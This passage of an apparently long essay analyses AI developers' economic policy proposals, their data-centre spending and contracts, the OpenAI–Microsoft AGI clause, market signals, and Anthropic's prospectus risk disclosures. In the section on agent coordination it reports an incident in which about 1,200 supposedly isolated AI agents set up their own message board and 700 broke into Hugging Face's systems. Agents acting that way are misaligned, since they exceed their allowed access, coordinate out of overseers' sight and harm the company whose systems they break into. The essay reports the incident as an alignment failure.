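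Total wages have not changed, and capital income has more than doubled. The government collects more money, so its tax base has shrunk only relative to the economy. Revenue would fall if AI replaced workers without adding much output. With output still at 100 and labour's share at 40%, the same tax rates would raise only 21. The proposals are mostly written for the growing economy, where the government can afford generous support if it manages to tax capital.

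Workers can also face a lot of hardship even if total wages hold steady. If a fifth of them lost their jobs and the rest shared the same 60, those still employed would earn 25% more on average and the others would earn nothing. Trammell and Ho, writing for the research group Epoch AI, add that inequality could rise greatly even if many well-paid jobs survive, because a much larger share of income would go to capital.

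The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo has a theory of the long run in which computers can do all economically valuable work (Restrepo, 2025). Labour's share of national income falls towards zero, and wages settle at the value of the computing power needed to reproduce a person's work. That wage could be good or poor depending on how scarce computing power is, so a tiny labour share does not have to mean poverty. But people with only their labour to sell would fall further and further behind the owners of computers.

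Anthropic's economists have put numbers on the next few years. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, model three scenarios up to 2030:

- **Modest:** AI adds less than half a percentage point to economic growth by 2030 and a tenth of a point to unemployment.
- **Substantial:** by 2030, AI raises output by about 8% and reduces employment in cognitive jobs by about 4%.
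- **Extreme:** AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Growth reaches 15% a year, labour's share falls from 60% to 45%, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

All of these figures come from the researchers' model. The researchers separately surveyed US adults about what they expected from AI. Views varied widely, but the median answers were consistent with the substantial scenario. These expectations do not make the scenario any more likely.

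Even the extreme scenario leaves labour with a larger share than the example above. With a 45% share, total wages recover once output has grown by a third, which takes just over two years at 15% a year. The more urgent problem in that scenario is that many people would be out of work and would not share in those wages.

### OpenAI: a public wealth fund and new taxes

The most ambitious of the policy ideas OpenAI published in April 2026 is a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. The fund would invest in AI companies and in businesses that use AI. It could pay the returns directly to citizens, much as Alaska pays its residents a dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. OpenAI suggested that governments and AI companies work out together who would pay into it.

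After the change, a fund that owned a tenth of all capital in the example economy would receive 9 a year, or 6% of output. That would be a useful dividend, but someone has to supply the fund's assets. If the government buys shares at market prices, those prices already include the AI profits that investors expect, so the public gets a windfall only if profits turn out higher. If companies hand over shares, the public gains at the expense of existing shareholders. How much the fund redistributes therefore depends on who supplies its assets, which OpenAI left open.

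OpenAI also wants governments to rely less on income and payroll taxes. City AM's *OpenAI calls for ‘tax on automated labour’ as it sounds alarm* reported that the company proposed higher taxes on corporate profits and capital gains, along with "targeted measures on sustained AI-driven returns", including a tax on automated labour. Taxes on capital income and on automation affect a company's decision to replace staff differently, though they can raise the same amount of money.

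*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) explains the difference with a model of competing firms. A firm that automates keeps all the savings in wages, but most of the loss from its former workers' reduced spending falls on other firms. Each firm therefore automates more than is best for firms as a group, which hurts both profits and workers' incomes. A tax on capital income doesn't change this incentive, because it takes the same fraction of profit whether or not the firm automates. A universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, supports spending but doesn't change the incentive either. Retraining workers and giving them shares in the firm reduce the problem, but only a tax on automation itself removes it.

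That result holds only if lost spending is a serious problem. If the owners of capital spend or invest their gains, or if AI makes goods much cheaper, an automation tax could mostly slow useful progress. It would also be hard to administer, since a tax office would have to decide whether a new program had replaced a worker or made one more productive. OpenAI's list makes most sense as two separate policies, a tax on capital income to pay for support and a tax on automation to slow displacement if it happens too fast.

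Another proposal would let workers take some of the gains as time off. Employers and unions would pilot a 32-hour week at full pay, while keeping output and service at the same level. Workers who previously worked 40 hours would have to produce 25% more per hour. A firm whose productivity rose that much could instead save money by keeping the 40-hour week and employing a fifth fewer people. Many firms would therefore need an incentive to choose the shorter week. The pilots also wouldn't help people who had already lost their jobs.

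OpenAI's web page *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the company's proposals "intentionally early and exploratory". By 9 June the company had received more than 400 responses and had stopped taking submissions by email. It was choosing recipients for research grants of up to $100,000 and up to $1 million in credits for using its models. The page does not mention any changes to the proposals based on the responses.

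Critics quoted by Fortune in April saw the document as cover for "regulatory nihilism". In their view, OpenAI was promoting sweeping reforms that no legislature would pass soon, which drew attention away from rules that could bind it now. OpenAI described the ideas as a starting point for others to challenge or choose among, which addresses the complaint that they are vague but not the one about motive. The charge seems too strong as a reading of the text, since a company hostile to all government action would be unlikely to propose higher taxes on its own profits. But a company can propose a tax without committing to support a bill, so OpenAI's position on actual bills would be better evidence of its motives.

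### Anthropic: a different response for each level of unemployment

Anthropic is more specific about timing. Its *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) sorts policies for the United States into tiers by how bad unemployment gets. The recommendations cover AI that already exists or will arrive within roughly a year, so only the last tier is really a plan for AGI.

Anthropic would prepare while unemployment is about 5% and the economy still looks normal. Its main proposal is to give every American an investment account, starting with children, young adults and workers in occupations exposed to AI. Shares in AI companies could help fund the accounts, and holders could use the money to retrain or move. Anthropic admits that the accounts would not help people who lose their jobs soon, because the money would take time to grow. It also suggests wage insurance, which temporarily tops up the pay of people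 who lose a job and take a worse one. Studies in the US found that wage insurance raised employment, but evidence from Canada and Germany was less encouraging.

At about 10%, Anthropic would prioritize unemployment insurance. In past recessions, Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions of benefits. Anthropic would make longer benefits start automatically in all states, and would add monthly payments for people who have run out of benefits or never found a first job. It would also support rules and incentives to slow how quickly firms replace workers. These would have to apply to every firm, because "any firm that slows down alone simply cedes the market". *The AI Layoff Trap* describes a similar problem, in which no firm gains by holding back on its own.

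If unemployment passed its historical peaks, the government would have to replace the incomes of a large part of the workforce for years. Anthropic says it is not ready to recommend specific policies for that situation, but it lists candidates, including higher capital gains taxes, levies on AI use measured in computing power or in tokens (the units of text that models process), basic income and sovereign wealth funds. It says it is willing to pay its "fair share" but does not give a figure.

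The framework's most useful warning is that the measures it recommends for a temporary shock could do harm in a permanent one, because they tie income more firmly to having a job. A tax credit for keeping staff makes sense if the jobs will recover, but could preserve pointless work if they won't. A government would have to decide which kind of shock it faced while the shock was still happening, and a rise in unemployment from 5% to 10% would look the same in either case. Anthropic also considers a future in which job displacement coincides with inflation or a fiscal crisis. For that case it proposes measures that need no new spending, such as regulation, although these could hardly replace lost incomes on a large scale.

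### Google DeepMind: the case for a negative income tax

In the research paper *Economic Policy for AGI*, Google DeepMind researchers assess a wider set of 24 policies on labour, welfare and taxation. They consider futures ranging from mild disruption, in which people need time to change jobs, to a theoretical limit at which the economy hardly needs human work. They recommend a phased "least regret" strategy of policies that do tolerably well whichever future arrives. The strategy centres on a negative income tax, supported by targeted industrial policy.

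A negative income tax pays money to people with low incomes and takes it from people with higher ones, using a single formula:

payment = guaranteed income − (withdrawal rate × earnings)

With a guarantee of $12,000 and a withdrawal rate of 50%, somebody with no earnings receives $12,000. Somebody who earns $10,000 receives $7,000 and has $17,000 in total. The payment reaches zero at earnings of $24,000, and people who earn more than that pay tax.

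A negative income tax suits an uncertain future because it adjusts automatically. If a worker's pay falls from $20,000 to $10,000, the payment rises from $2,000 to $7,000, so the worker loses $5,000 instead of $10,000. Nobody has to prove that AI caused the pay cut, and the worker doesn't have to lose the job first. People always end up with more money if they earn more, but the payment shrinks by 50 cents for each extra dollar they earn, which acts as a steep tax on the poorest workers. The US government tested the idea in several experiments between 1968 and 1982, and participants worked somewhat less. This would be a smaller problem if jobs were scarce.

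The main difficulty with a negative income tax is paying for it. If half of the 100 people in the example economy had no earnings and the government guaranteed everyone a fifth of average output, supporting those 50 people would cost 15, almost half of the government's revenue of 31.5, before any payments to low earners. A negative income tax is a good way to distribute money, but it would need taxes like those in OpenAI's or Anthropic's plans to raise it.

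The researchers used AI agents to score the 24 policies, in what they call an "automated, multi-agent evaluation methodology". Agents can apply the same questions to every policy in every future, which would be too laborious for a panel of economists, and researchers can repeat the exercise with different assumptions. However, the scores can't be checked against real outcomes, because nobody has ever seen an economy without work. The agents have also learned from what economists have written, and many economists have liked the negative income tax since Milton Friedman popularised it in 1962, so a high score for that policy may partly reflect its reputation.

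Adding more agents doesn't help much if they are copies of one model, since they tend to make the same mistakes. The scores are probably worth about as much as a well-organised literature review. They would be worth more if the ranking stayed the same with models from different companies, and if economists who had not seen it produced a similar one.

Jacobs and Imas (2026) evaluate eleven policies in an essay for general readers, also called *Economic Policy for AGI*. They ask whether each policy protects people's welfare, preserves their agency and democratic power, would work in different scenarios, and is feasible to introduce. These criteria can conflict. A negative income tax could do well on welfare but worse on agency, because people who live on government payments can vote or protest but can't strike as workers can. A legislature could also cut the payments in any budget. Shares that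 citizens own outright, as in Anthropic's accounts, would be harder to take away but would pay little at first.

### Why wages might fall before jobs disappear

The economic policies above depend on knowing when AI is starting to transform the economy. Three Google DeepMind researchers, including Shane Legg, addressed this in "The Economics of Intelligence", an October 2026 essay for the DeepMind Institute. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) give the model behind the essay in *Organizing Intelligence*. They argue that tests of a single AI system against a single person are misleading, because companies, which combine people with different skills, do most of the economy's work.

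They distinguish two abilities. Competence is skill at tasks such as coding or writing, and raises how much each worker produces. Coordination is the ability to work with others, and determines how large a firm can grow before meetings and misunderstandings outweigh the benefits of dividing up the work. If c is the average coordination of a firm's members, its most productive size in their example is:

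best size = 1.75 / (1 − c) − 1

Productivity per member is highest in a firm of 6 members when c is 0.75, 34 when c is 0.95, and 174 when c is 0.99. When c is 1 or above, a bigger firm is always more productive per member. AI that passed this threshold could let one giant firm take over a large market.

The example economy has six coders, six writers and two coordinators. Coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers score the reverse. Coordinators score 1 at both but help everyone else work together. Coders and writers do badly alone, but mixed teams with a coordinator produce 13 units per person. At a price of 0.30 per unit, each coder or writer earns 4.15 and each coordinator earns 2.41.

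AI then arrives that is only as good as the average person working alone. A copy costs 1 to run and makes about 5 units in a well-sized AI firm, so AI firms can sell each unit for about 0.20. Human teams are still more productive and all 14 people keep their jobs, but the price of what they make has fallen by about a third. Coders and writers now earn 2.90 and coordinators 1.30, so total pay has fallen by almost a third.

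If AI then becomes better than every person at coding and writing but no better at coordinating, pay falls sharply, to 0.39 for coders and writers and 0.48 for coordinators. The coordinators are now the best paid, although they would come last on any test of individual skill. If AI also learns to coordinate, they lose this advantage and some become unemployed.

These results depend on people accepting very low pay, since in the example they stop working only if they earn less than 0.25. When Imas and colleagues raise that minimum to 1, jobs do disappear, sometimes suddenly. In one case all twelve coders and writers lose their jobs when AI coordination reaches about 0.85, well short of the threshold for giant firms. Income support would probably raise the minimum that people accept, so a generous policy could turn some wage cuts into job losses. This would change the wage and employment statistics,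 but it wouldn't necessarily be bad for the people concerned.

Imas and colleagues stress that their scenarios are not forecasts, but in a Substack summary Alex Imas wrote more boldly that AI's impact "will likely show up in wages before market structure or employment". If he is right, unemployment is the wrong choice for Anthropic's main trigger. In the 14-person economy, unemployment stays at zero while pay falls by almost a third, so a government that watched only unemployment would do nothing. Anthropic also tells governments to watch wages and labour's share of income, but it ties its thresholds to unemployment. A negative income tax would respond to the fall in pay straight away.

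### What the evidence of 2026 supports

So far the economy has changed much less than the models' abilities have. Imas and colleagues see no big effects on employment or market structure, but they do see leaner start-ups and steady or rising demand for experienced managers. Anthropic's framework cites evidence of weaker employment growth among entry-level workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. *0裁员，专家工资先降30%！DeepMind联创推演AI第一刀* (2026), an article on the DeepMind work by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, puts the fall in entry-level employment in exposed occupations at 7.7% to 19% and the fall in starting pay at 4.2%. Senior staff have done as well as before or better.

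In these figures, young workers' jobs have fallen by more than their pay, which is some evidence against the prediction that wages fall first. One likely reason is that the model lets wages adjust freely, whereas real employers dislike cutting pay and find it easier to stop hiring. The fall in entry-level jobs could also have causes other than AI, such as weaker demand or firms correcting earlier over-hiring. The prediction may still hold for experienced workers, whose pay could stagnate for years before anyone lost a job.

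The evidence on output is weaker still. EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* (2026) reported that Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, thinks data centre construction and rising share prices have clearly supported demand, but that the evidence for a small gain in productivity is early and debatable. The companies' account depends on that productivity gain. Construction can make an economy grow for a while even if the finished data centres never replace any workers.

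Imas and colleagues attribute the gap between AI's abilities and its economic effects to poor coordination among AI agents. They cite research in which teams of agents failed on 41% to 87% of tasks, and adding agents made performance on step-by-step planning 39% to 70% worse. But they also describe an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents set up their own message board, and 700 of them broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems. They rightly treat this as a failure of alignment, but it also suggests that agents can coordinate rather well when they settle on a goal, even a bad one.

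In "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and that its abilities will keep improving quickly, but they expect the speed of its effects to depend on how quickly people and organisations change. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers, such as proofs, and on open-ended ones, such as planning marketing or running a hospital ward, where success is harder to define. Much paid work is open-ended. They think institutions need reform and that society's resilience is the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

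Both explanations fit the data of 2026, but they lead to different predictions. If coordination between AI agents is the obstacle, AI companies can train their models to coordinate better, and the economy could change abruptly once they succeed. If organisations are the obstacle, better models will not speed up economic change much until managers, regulators and customers change how they work. Evidence would favour Kapoor and colleagues' explanation if AI agents became much better at working together but employment and firm size stayed almost unchanged for several years.

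The strongest objection to their view is that new firms don't have to wait for old ones to reform. 新智元 also reported that start-ups built around AI employ 25% fewer people than comparable firms. A firm staffed mostly by AI could compete without persuading anyone to reorganise, but it would still need licences, insurance and customers who trusted it, so such firms might spread quickly in software and slowly in medicine.

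A slower pace would strengthen the case for some of the companies' proposals. Anthropic's investment accounts would have decades to grow, and states would have time to replace the old computer systems that delayed unemployment payments during the pandemic. Taxes on AI use would be harder to justify, since they would slow the adoption of a technology that was not yet displacing many people. The case for the negative income tax depends least on the pace, because its payments are based on what people earn rather than on predictions about AI.

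## What do the companies' spending and contracts assume about AGI?

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta expect to spend more than $700 billion on data centres and other long-lived assets in 2026, and Anthropic has signed contracts worth more than 50 times its latest quarterly revenue. This spending is a costly signal, meaning an action that would be expensive for a company that did not believe what it was saying, whereas publishing an economic proposal costs almost nothing. The spending shows that the companies expect AI to earn a great deal of money, which could happen well before AGI arrives, or without it.

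### What the companies have committed

Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets, which for these companies are now mostly data centres and the chips inside them. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) put the four companies' total for July to September at over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. The companies have also raised their forecasts for 2026 during the year.

| | Forecast in January | Forecast in October |
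|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | At least $140 billion (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | At least $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

Microsoft's financial year ends in June, so its figure may not cover exactly the same months as the others. The company forecast $175 billion in July, then cut that by $5 billion because suppliers delivered capacity late, so the cut is not evidence of a change in demand.

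In the third quarter, Alphabet's capital expenditure was $51.4 billion, or 121% of the cash its business brought in, according to Rijo (2026) in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*. Alphabet sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes during the period. It is still very profitable, but outside investors now bear more of the risk. Rijo (2026) also reports, in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, that Alphabet has $1.08 trillion of commitments, some running past 2031.

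OpenAI gets much of its computing power from other companies. In October 2025 it contracted to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and later planned to buy 2 gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's Trainium chips. In November 2025 Altman put OpenAI's total commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. By February 2026 the company was reportedly telling investors to expect about $600 billion of spending on computing by 2030. The two totals cover different periods, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that part of the larger one was never a firm commitment.

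Anthropic's commitments are better documented because it had to disclose them before selling shares to the public. In its amended prospectus of 2 November 2026, it put them at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the company had left that total blank a week earlier.

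Some of this money may never be spent. AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026) classifies about $213.8 billion of it as cancellable or conditional. Anthropic's deal with SpaceX, for example, could cost up to $120.5 billion through 2029, but either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. However, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reported a further $150–175 billion in estimated computing payments that Anthropic left out of the total. The firm commitments therefore come to about $680 billion, but the eventual bill could pass $1 trillion.

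Adding the companies' figures together would count some of the money twice. Anthropic has promised Google's cloud business about $121.3 billion, and Google will spend part of its own budget on the machines that serve that contract.

### What the equipment has to earn

A company that buys equipment has to recover the price before the equipment wears out or becomes obsolete. It also has to pay a return to whoever supplied the money. The yearly amount works like the payment on a loan:

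annual payment = price × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Here r is the required return and n is the equipment's life in years. For $100 billion of equipment, a 10% return and a five-year life, the payment is $26.4 billion a year. Revenue has to be higher because the owner also pays for electricity, staff and repairs. If those costs take 40% of revenue, the margin before capital costs is 60%, and revenue must reach 26.4 / 0.6, or about $44 billion a year.

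The revenue required depends heavily on how long the chips stay useful. If they last three years instead of five, the same equipment needs about $67 billion of revenue a year. If they last five years but a price war cuts the margin to 40%, it needs $66 billion a year.

The midpoint of the four companies' spending forecasts for 2026 is $730 billion. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts chips and other gear at around 80% of a data centre's cost, which would mean $584 billion of equipment and $146 billion of buildings. If the equipment lasts five years and the buildings 20, the companies need about $171 billion a year to recover their money with a 10% return. That takes about $285 billion of revenue a year, or $420 billion if the equipment lasts only three years. Both revenue figures are somewhat too high for AI alone, since Amazon also builds warehouses and Meta uses many of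 its machines to choose advertisements.

They also cover only one year of spending. If the four companies spent $730 billion every year for five years, they would be paying for five years' worth of equipment at once and would need about $1.4 trillion of revenue a year. The 191 technology companies in the S&P 1500, an index of American shares, had total revenue of $2.4 trillion last year, according to *Uber said $6tn. SpaceX said $28.5tn. Anthropic says more* (Dina, 2026).

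The calculation is simpler for Anthropic because much of what it has agreed to buy is a service whose price already includes the supplier's capital costs. It expects to pay $69.8 billion for computing in the 12 months after September 2026. Its third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, or $68 billion a year at that rate. If revenue stopped growing, it would not cover the computing bill, even before salaries.

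In the second quarter, Anthropic's revenue was about 2.1 times its computing costs. To keep that ratio, it would need roughly $145 billion of revenue over the 12 months, so revenue would have to grow by about a third every quarter. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. This calculation may slightly overstate the revenue Anthropic needs, because some of the $69.8 billion may buy equipment that lasts for years. Anthropic could also survive a bad year, since its cash, short-term investments and credit line came to $146.6 billion.

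### AGI or ordinary demand?

None of these sums requires AGI. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) quotes the analyst Ben Bajarin's estimate that businesses outside China spend almost $1.5 trillion a year on enterprise software. AI would have to become an industry of roughly that size within about five years. That would be extraordinarily fast, but software became an industry that large without matching people at most cognitive tasks. It would be enough if employers paid $10,000 a year for an AI assistant for each of 140 million workers. The assistant would have to be good, but it could still need a person to check its work.

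In August 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic was likely to tell investors that its potential revenue was above $30 trillion a year. Dina explains that the estimate counts the human work AI could do, rather than what customers now spend on software. The world's workers earn very roughly $60 trillion a year in total. An AI system that could do half of the world's paid work by value would come close to AGI as OpenAI's charter defines it.

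Anthropic's $30 trillion estimate describes what a company could collect if it had every possible customer and no competitors. SpaceX had claimed $28.5 trillion before its own listing, and Uber claimed $6 trillion in 2019 by counting the mileage of every private car in the world as well as public transport. Companies don't base their orders on the full figure. The $1.4 trillion that would pay for five years of spending is less than 5% of Anthropic's estimate.

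Present demand also explains much of the hurry to buy computing power. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. It attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing power bought under short-term commitments, which cost much more than its multi-year contracts, and a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations. Anthropic apparently needed the computing power immediately to serve customers and train new models, whereas a company preparing only for a distant AGI could have waited for cheaper capacity.

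Anthropic's customers can leave faster than it can get out of its contracts. Fried notes that many customers pay by usage and make no multi-year commitment, while Anthropic has to make minimum payments for years even if it doesn't use the capacity. Its five largest customers bring in about a quarter of its revenue. Anthropic also estimated that price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. An AI company could therefore lose enough demand to go bankrupt even if the technology kept improving, because a rival might offer the same abilities for less.

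Faster progress towards AGI could lower or raise the value of the equipment. If AI helps engineers design better chips, today's chips may be obsolete in three years instead of five. But if better models run on old chips, those chips can do more valuable work as they age. Old chips would probably keep their value while computing power stayed scarce and lose it quickly once supply caught up with demand.

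Anthropic's business plan depends more directly on something like AGI than its ability to pay its bills does. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) identifies the core of the plan as "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. Anthropic could therefore earn enough from ordinary services to pay for the data centres and still fail because another developer automated its own research first. This helps explain why developers that already have profitable products would keep investing more.

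### The clause that depended on AGI

One major contract, from Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI in 2019, explicitly depended on AGI. Microsoft could sell products built on OpenAI's earlier technology, but its licence excluded AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached it. The exclusion protected OpenAI's mission by preventing an investor from owning the technology that OpenAI had promised to use for the benefit of humanity.

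The definition in OpenAI's charter is hard to apply in a contract worth billions. In December 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a financial test in 2023. OpenAI would reach AGI when it had systems capable of generating the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. Profits are easier to measure than intelligence, though the companies could still disagree about what a system was "capable of generating". Profits also have little to do with how general a system is. A company could earn $100 billion from advertising with quite narrow AI, and a system that matched people at everything might earn far less if several rivals had one too.

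In January 2025, Microsoft (2025) still said that its access to OpenAI's technology, its revenue sharing and its exclusive rights ran through 2030. A new agreement, which OpenAI (2025) announced that October, changed the consequences of declaring AGI and required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration. Verification would end Microsoft's exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue. It would also end Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, unless that access had already expired in 2030. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including models developed after AGI. The agreement also freed Microsoft to pursue AGI on its own or with others.

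The two companies had opposite interests in the panel's answer. OpenAI paid Microsoft 20% of its revenue, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, so for every $10 billion of sales after verification, OpenAI would have kept $2 billion that otherwise went to Microsoft. A panel was a reasonable way to handle that conflict because neither company could be trusted to judge alone.

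The panel never had to decide. On 27 February 2026 the companies confirmed that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for verifying it had not changed. Two months later, on 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement, and these terms are now in force:

- Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive.
- OpenAI pays Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap that the companies have not disclosed.
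- Microsoft no longer shares revenue with OpenAI. It had been paying a share on the OpenAI products it resold, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026).
- Microsoft remains OpenAI's primary cloud partner and normally gets its products first, but OpenAI can sell them through any cloud provider.

OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The software developer Willison (2026) and the analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) both read those words as the end of the AGI clause. The terms now depend on dates and a cap instead of a judgement about intelligence, so a declaration of AGI would no longer change what either company owes the other.

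OpenAI said the amendment gave both companies more predictability, but exclusivity was probably the more immediate reason for it. Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and Directions on Microsoft says Microsoft had hinted that it might dispute OpenAI's deal with Amazon. A company that wants to sell shares also has good reason to remove a term that would let a panel change its finances.

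The end of the clause does not show that either company had stopped expecting AGI. A vague trigger does little harm while everyone thinks AGI is decades away, but it becomes a serious problem when one side might invoke it next year. Just over four months after the amendment, Brockman told reporters that GPT-6 Astra qualified as AGI. Under the October 2025 terms, a formal declaration of AGI could have started a dispute over billions of dollars.

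### Do investors expect AGI?

Bond prices give one indication of what investors expect. People who think they will be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. Borrowers then have to offer higher interest to attract the savings that remain. Economists summarise this in a formula:

real interest rate = impatience + risk aversion × expected growth

The real interest rate is the interest rate after inflation. Impatience is how strongly people prefer having things now to having them later, and risk aversion here measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. With impatience of 1%, risk aversion of 1 and growth of 2% a year, the real rate is 3%. If growth rose to 15%, the figure for 2030 in the extreme scenario from Anthropic's economists, the real rate would be 16%. With risk aversion of 2, it would be 5% at 2% growth and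 31% at 15% growth.

In the 2023 essay *AGI and the EMH*, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish used this reasoning to argue that markets did not expect AGI to transform the economy within about 30 years. They noted that fear of a catastrophe would raise rates too, since people who expect to die soon have little reason to save. Long-term real rates were low, so investors seemed to expect neither outcome. In 2025, ten-year inflation-protected US government bonds still yielded only about 2%.

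Investors might give AGI some chance without being confident in it. Suppose they see a 10% chance that growth will average 15% over the next ten years, and a 90% chance that it will average 2%. With impatience of 1% and risk aversion of 1, the ten-year interest rate would rise only from 3% to about 3.7%. That is below 4.3%, the average of the rates implied by the two scenarios, because investors care more about having money in the future where they are poorer. If the chance of fast growth were 50%, the rate would be about 7.5%. Yields near 2% are therefore very hard to reconcile with a 50% chance of explosive growth, but other influences on bonds could easily hide the effect of a 10% chance.

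In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi tested the idea on shorter-term movements in US bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks on ordinary government bonds, inflation-protected ones and corporate bonds. Yields should have risen if each release had made investors expect faster growth. In the researchers' model, the fall means that investors expected slower growth, or thought extreme outcomes such as human extinction or a world without scarcity had become less likely.

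New models may not have convinced investors that AGI was further away. A release moves prices only as far as it surprises investors, so even an impressive model can lower yields if they expected more. There were also few major releases in those two years, and inflation figures and central bank decisions moved bond yields in the same weeks.

The formula also treats the economy as one typical person. If AI makes a few owners rich and puts everyone else's job at risk, most people have good reason to save more, which pushes interest rates down even if the economy is growing quickly. Companies that borrow to build data centres push rates up, whether or not the data centres ever run an AGI. An investor who is sure the market is wrong can bet against long-term bonds, but may have to pay to hold that bet for years before it succeeds.

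Valuations of AI companies suggest more optimism. In October 2026, Tully gave an anticipated valuation of $1.8 to $2.0 trillion for Anthropic's listing. If investors buy at the lower figure, want a 10% annual return and receive no payouts for five years, Anthropic must be worth about $2.9 trillion at the end of that period. If its profits then grew by 4% a year, they would have to start at about $174 billion a year to justify that value. By comparison, Alphabet's third-quarter profit of $26.2 billion equals about $105 billion a year.

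Anyone who pays that price is betting that Anthropic will become one of the most profitable companies in history, but the $30 trillion market implies much more than that. A company with a tenth of that market would have $3 trillion in revenue, more than all 191 technology companies in Dina's comparison.

Even this reading is uncertain. Tully expected the offering to raise about $100 billion, or roughly 5% of the company's value, so a small group of buyers would set the price of the whole company, and they may not be thinking about AGI at all. The investor Tomasz Tunguz, quoted by Fried, laid out the cases for and against a very large valuation without relying on AGI. He based the case for it on Anthropic's fast growth and operating profit, and the case against it on the company's computing commitments and the risk that customers leave.

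### The same dangers, written for investors

Anthropic's prospectus covers many of the dangers in Amodei's essays. Under US law, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue the company if its prospectus makes a materially false statement or leaves out a material fact, without proving that the company meant to deceive them. An essay published by a private company carries no comparable liability. OpenAI filed its draft prospectus confidentially in June, so of the two, only Anthropic's can be compared with the developer's other public statements.

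Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) compared the length of the risk sections in several companies' filings and found 69,800 words in Anthropic's and 15,600 in Meta's. The length is weak evidence of how worried Anthropic is, because a company loses little by listing one more risk and may face a lawsuit if it leaves one out.

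Mowshowitz, who has long warned about existential risk, thinks Anthropic's prospectus plays the danger down. He finds that it mentions existential risk only briefly, leaves out who would be causing it, and tends to treat alignment as an ordinary engineering problem. The wording supports him. Amodei had warned in September that within six to 12 months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents capable of taking over the entire internet. In the prospectus, Anthropic gave no date when it wrote that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) includes both passages.

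Some of this difference arises because a prospectus is meant to tell investors how they could lose money. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns that its models may improve too quickly for adequate safety measures, and it lists the consequences as safety incidents, regulation and damage to its reputation. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei writes about the consequences for everyone else. Someone who read only the prospectus would know that Anthropic considers its technology dangerous, but might not realise how soon its chief executive expects the worst dangers.

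The prospectus is much closer to the essays when it discusses recursive self-improvement. In the November amendment, Anthropic added that, according to its internal estimates, it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI." This is a weaker claim than Amodei's January forecast of AI that builds its successor autonomously, because people can still direct research that AI has greatly accelerated.

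But the statement is better evidence of what Anthropic believes, because the company made it under legal liability and based it on internal estimates. The prospect may have excited some investors, but meeting the definition would also trigger extra safety requirements, so the statement was not simply good publicity. It suggests that Anthropic's talk of AI accelerating AI research reflects what the company really expects, at least for the near future.

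Anthropic was more guarded with investors about slowing down. Mowshowitz reports that it would let outside evaluators work inside the company, but would carry out the rest of Amodei's proposal for pacing frontier AI development only if the whole industry did too.

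## Have the companies done what their plans promised?

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed parts of their work in 2026, after dropping promises that would have bound them more tightly. OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond" of February 2023 is the easiest plan to check, because it is nearly four years old and covers release, review, computing power and profit.

### What OpenAI promised in 2023

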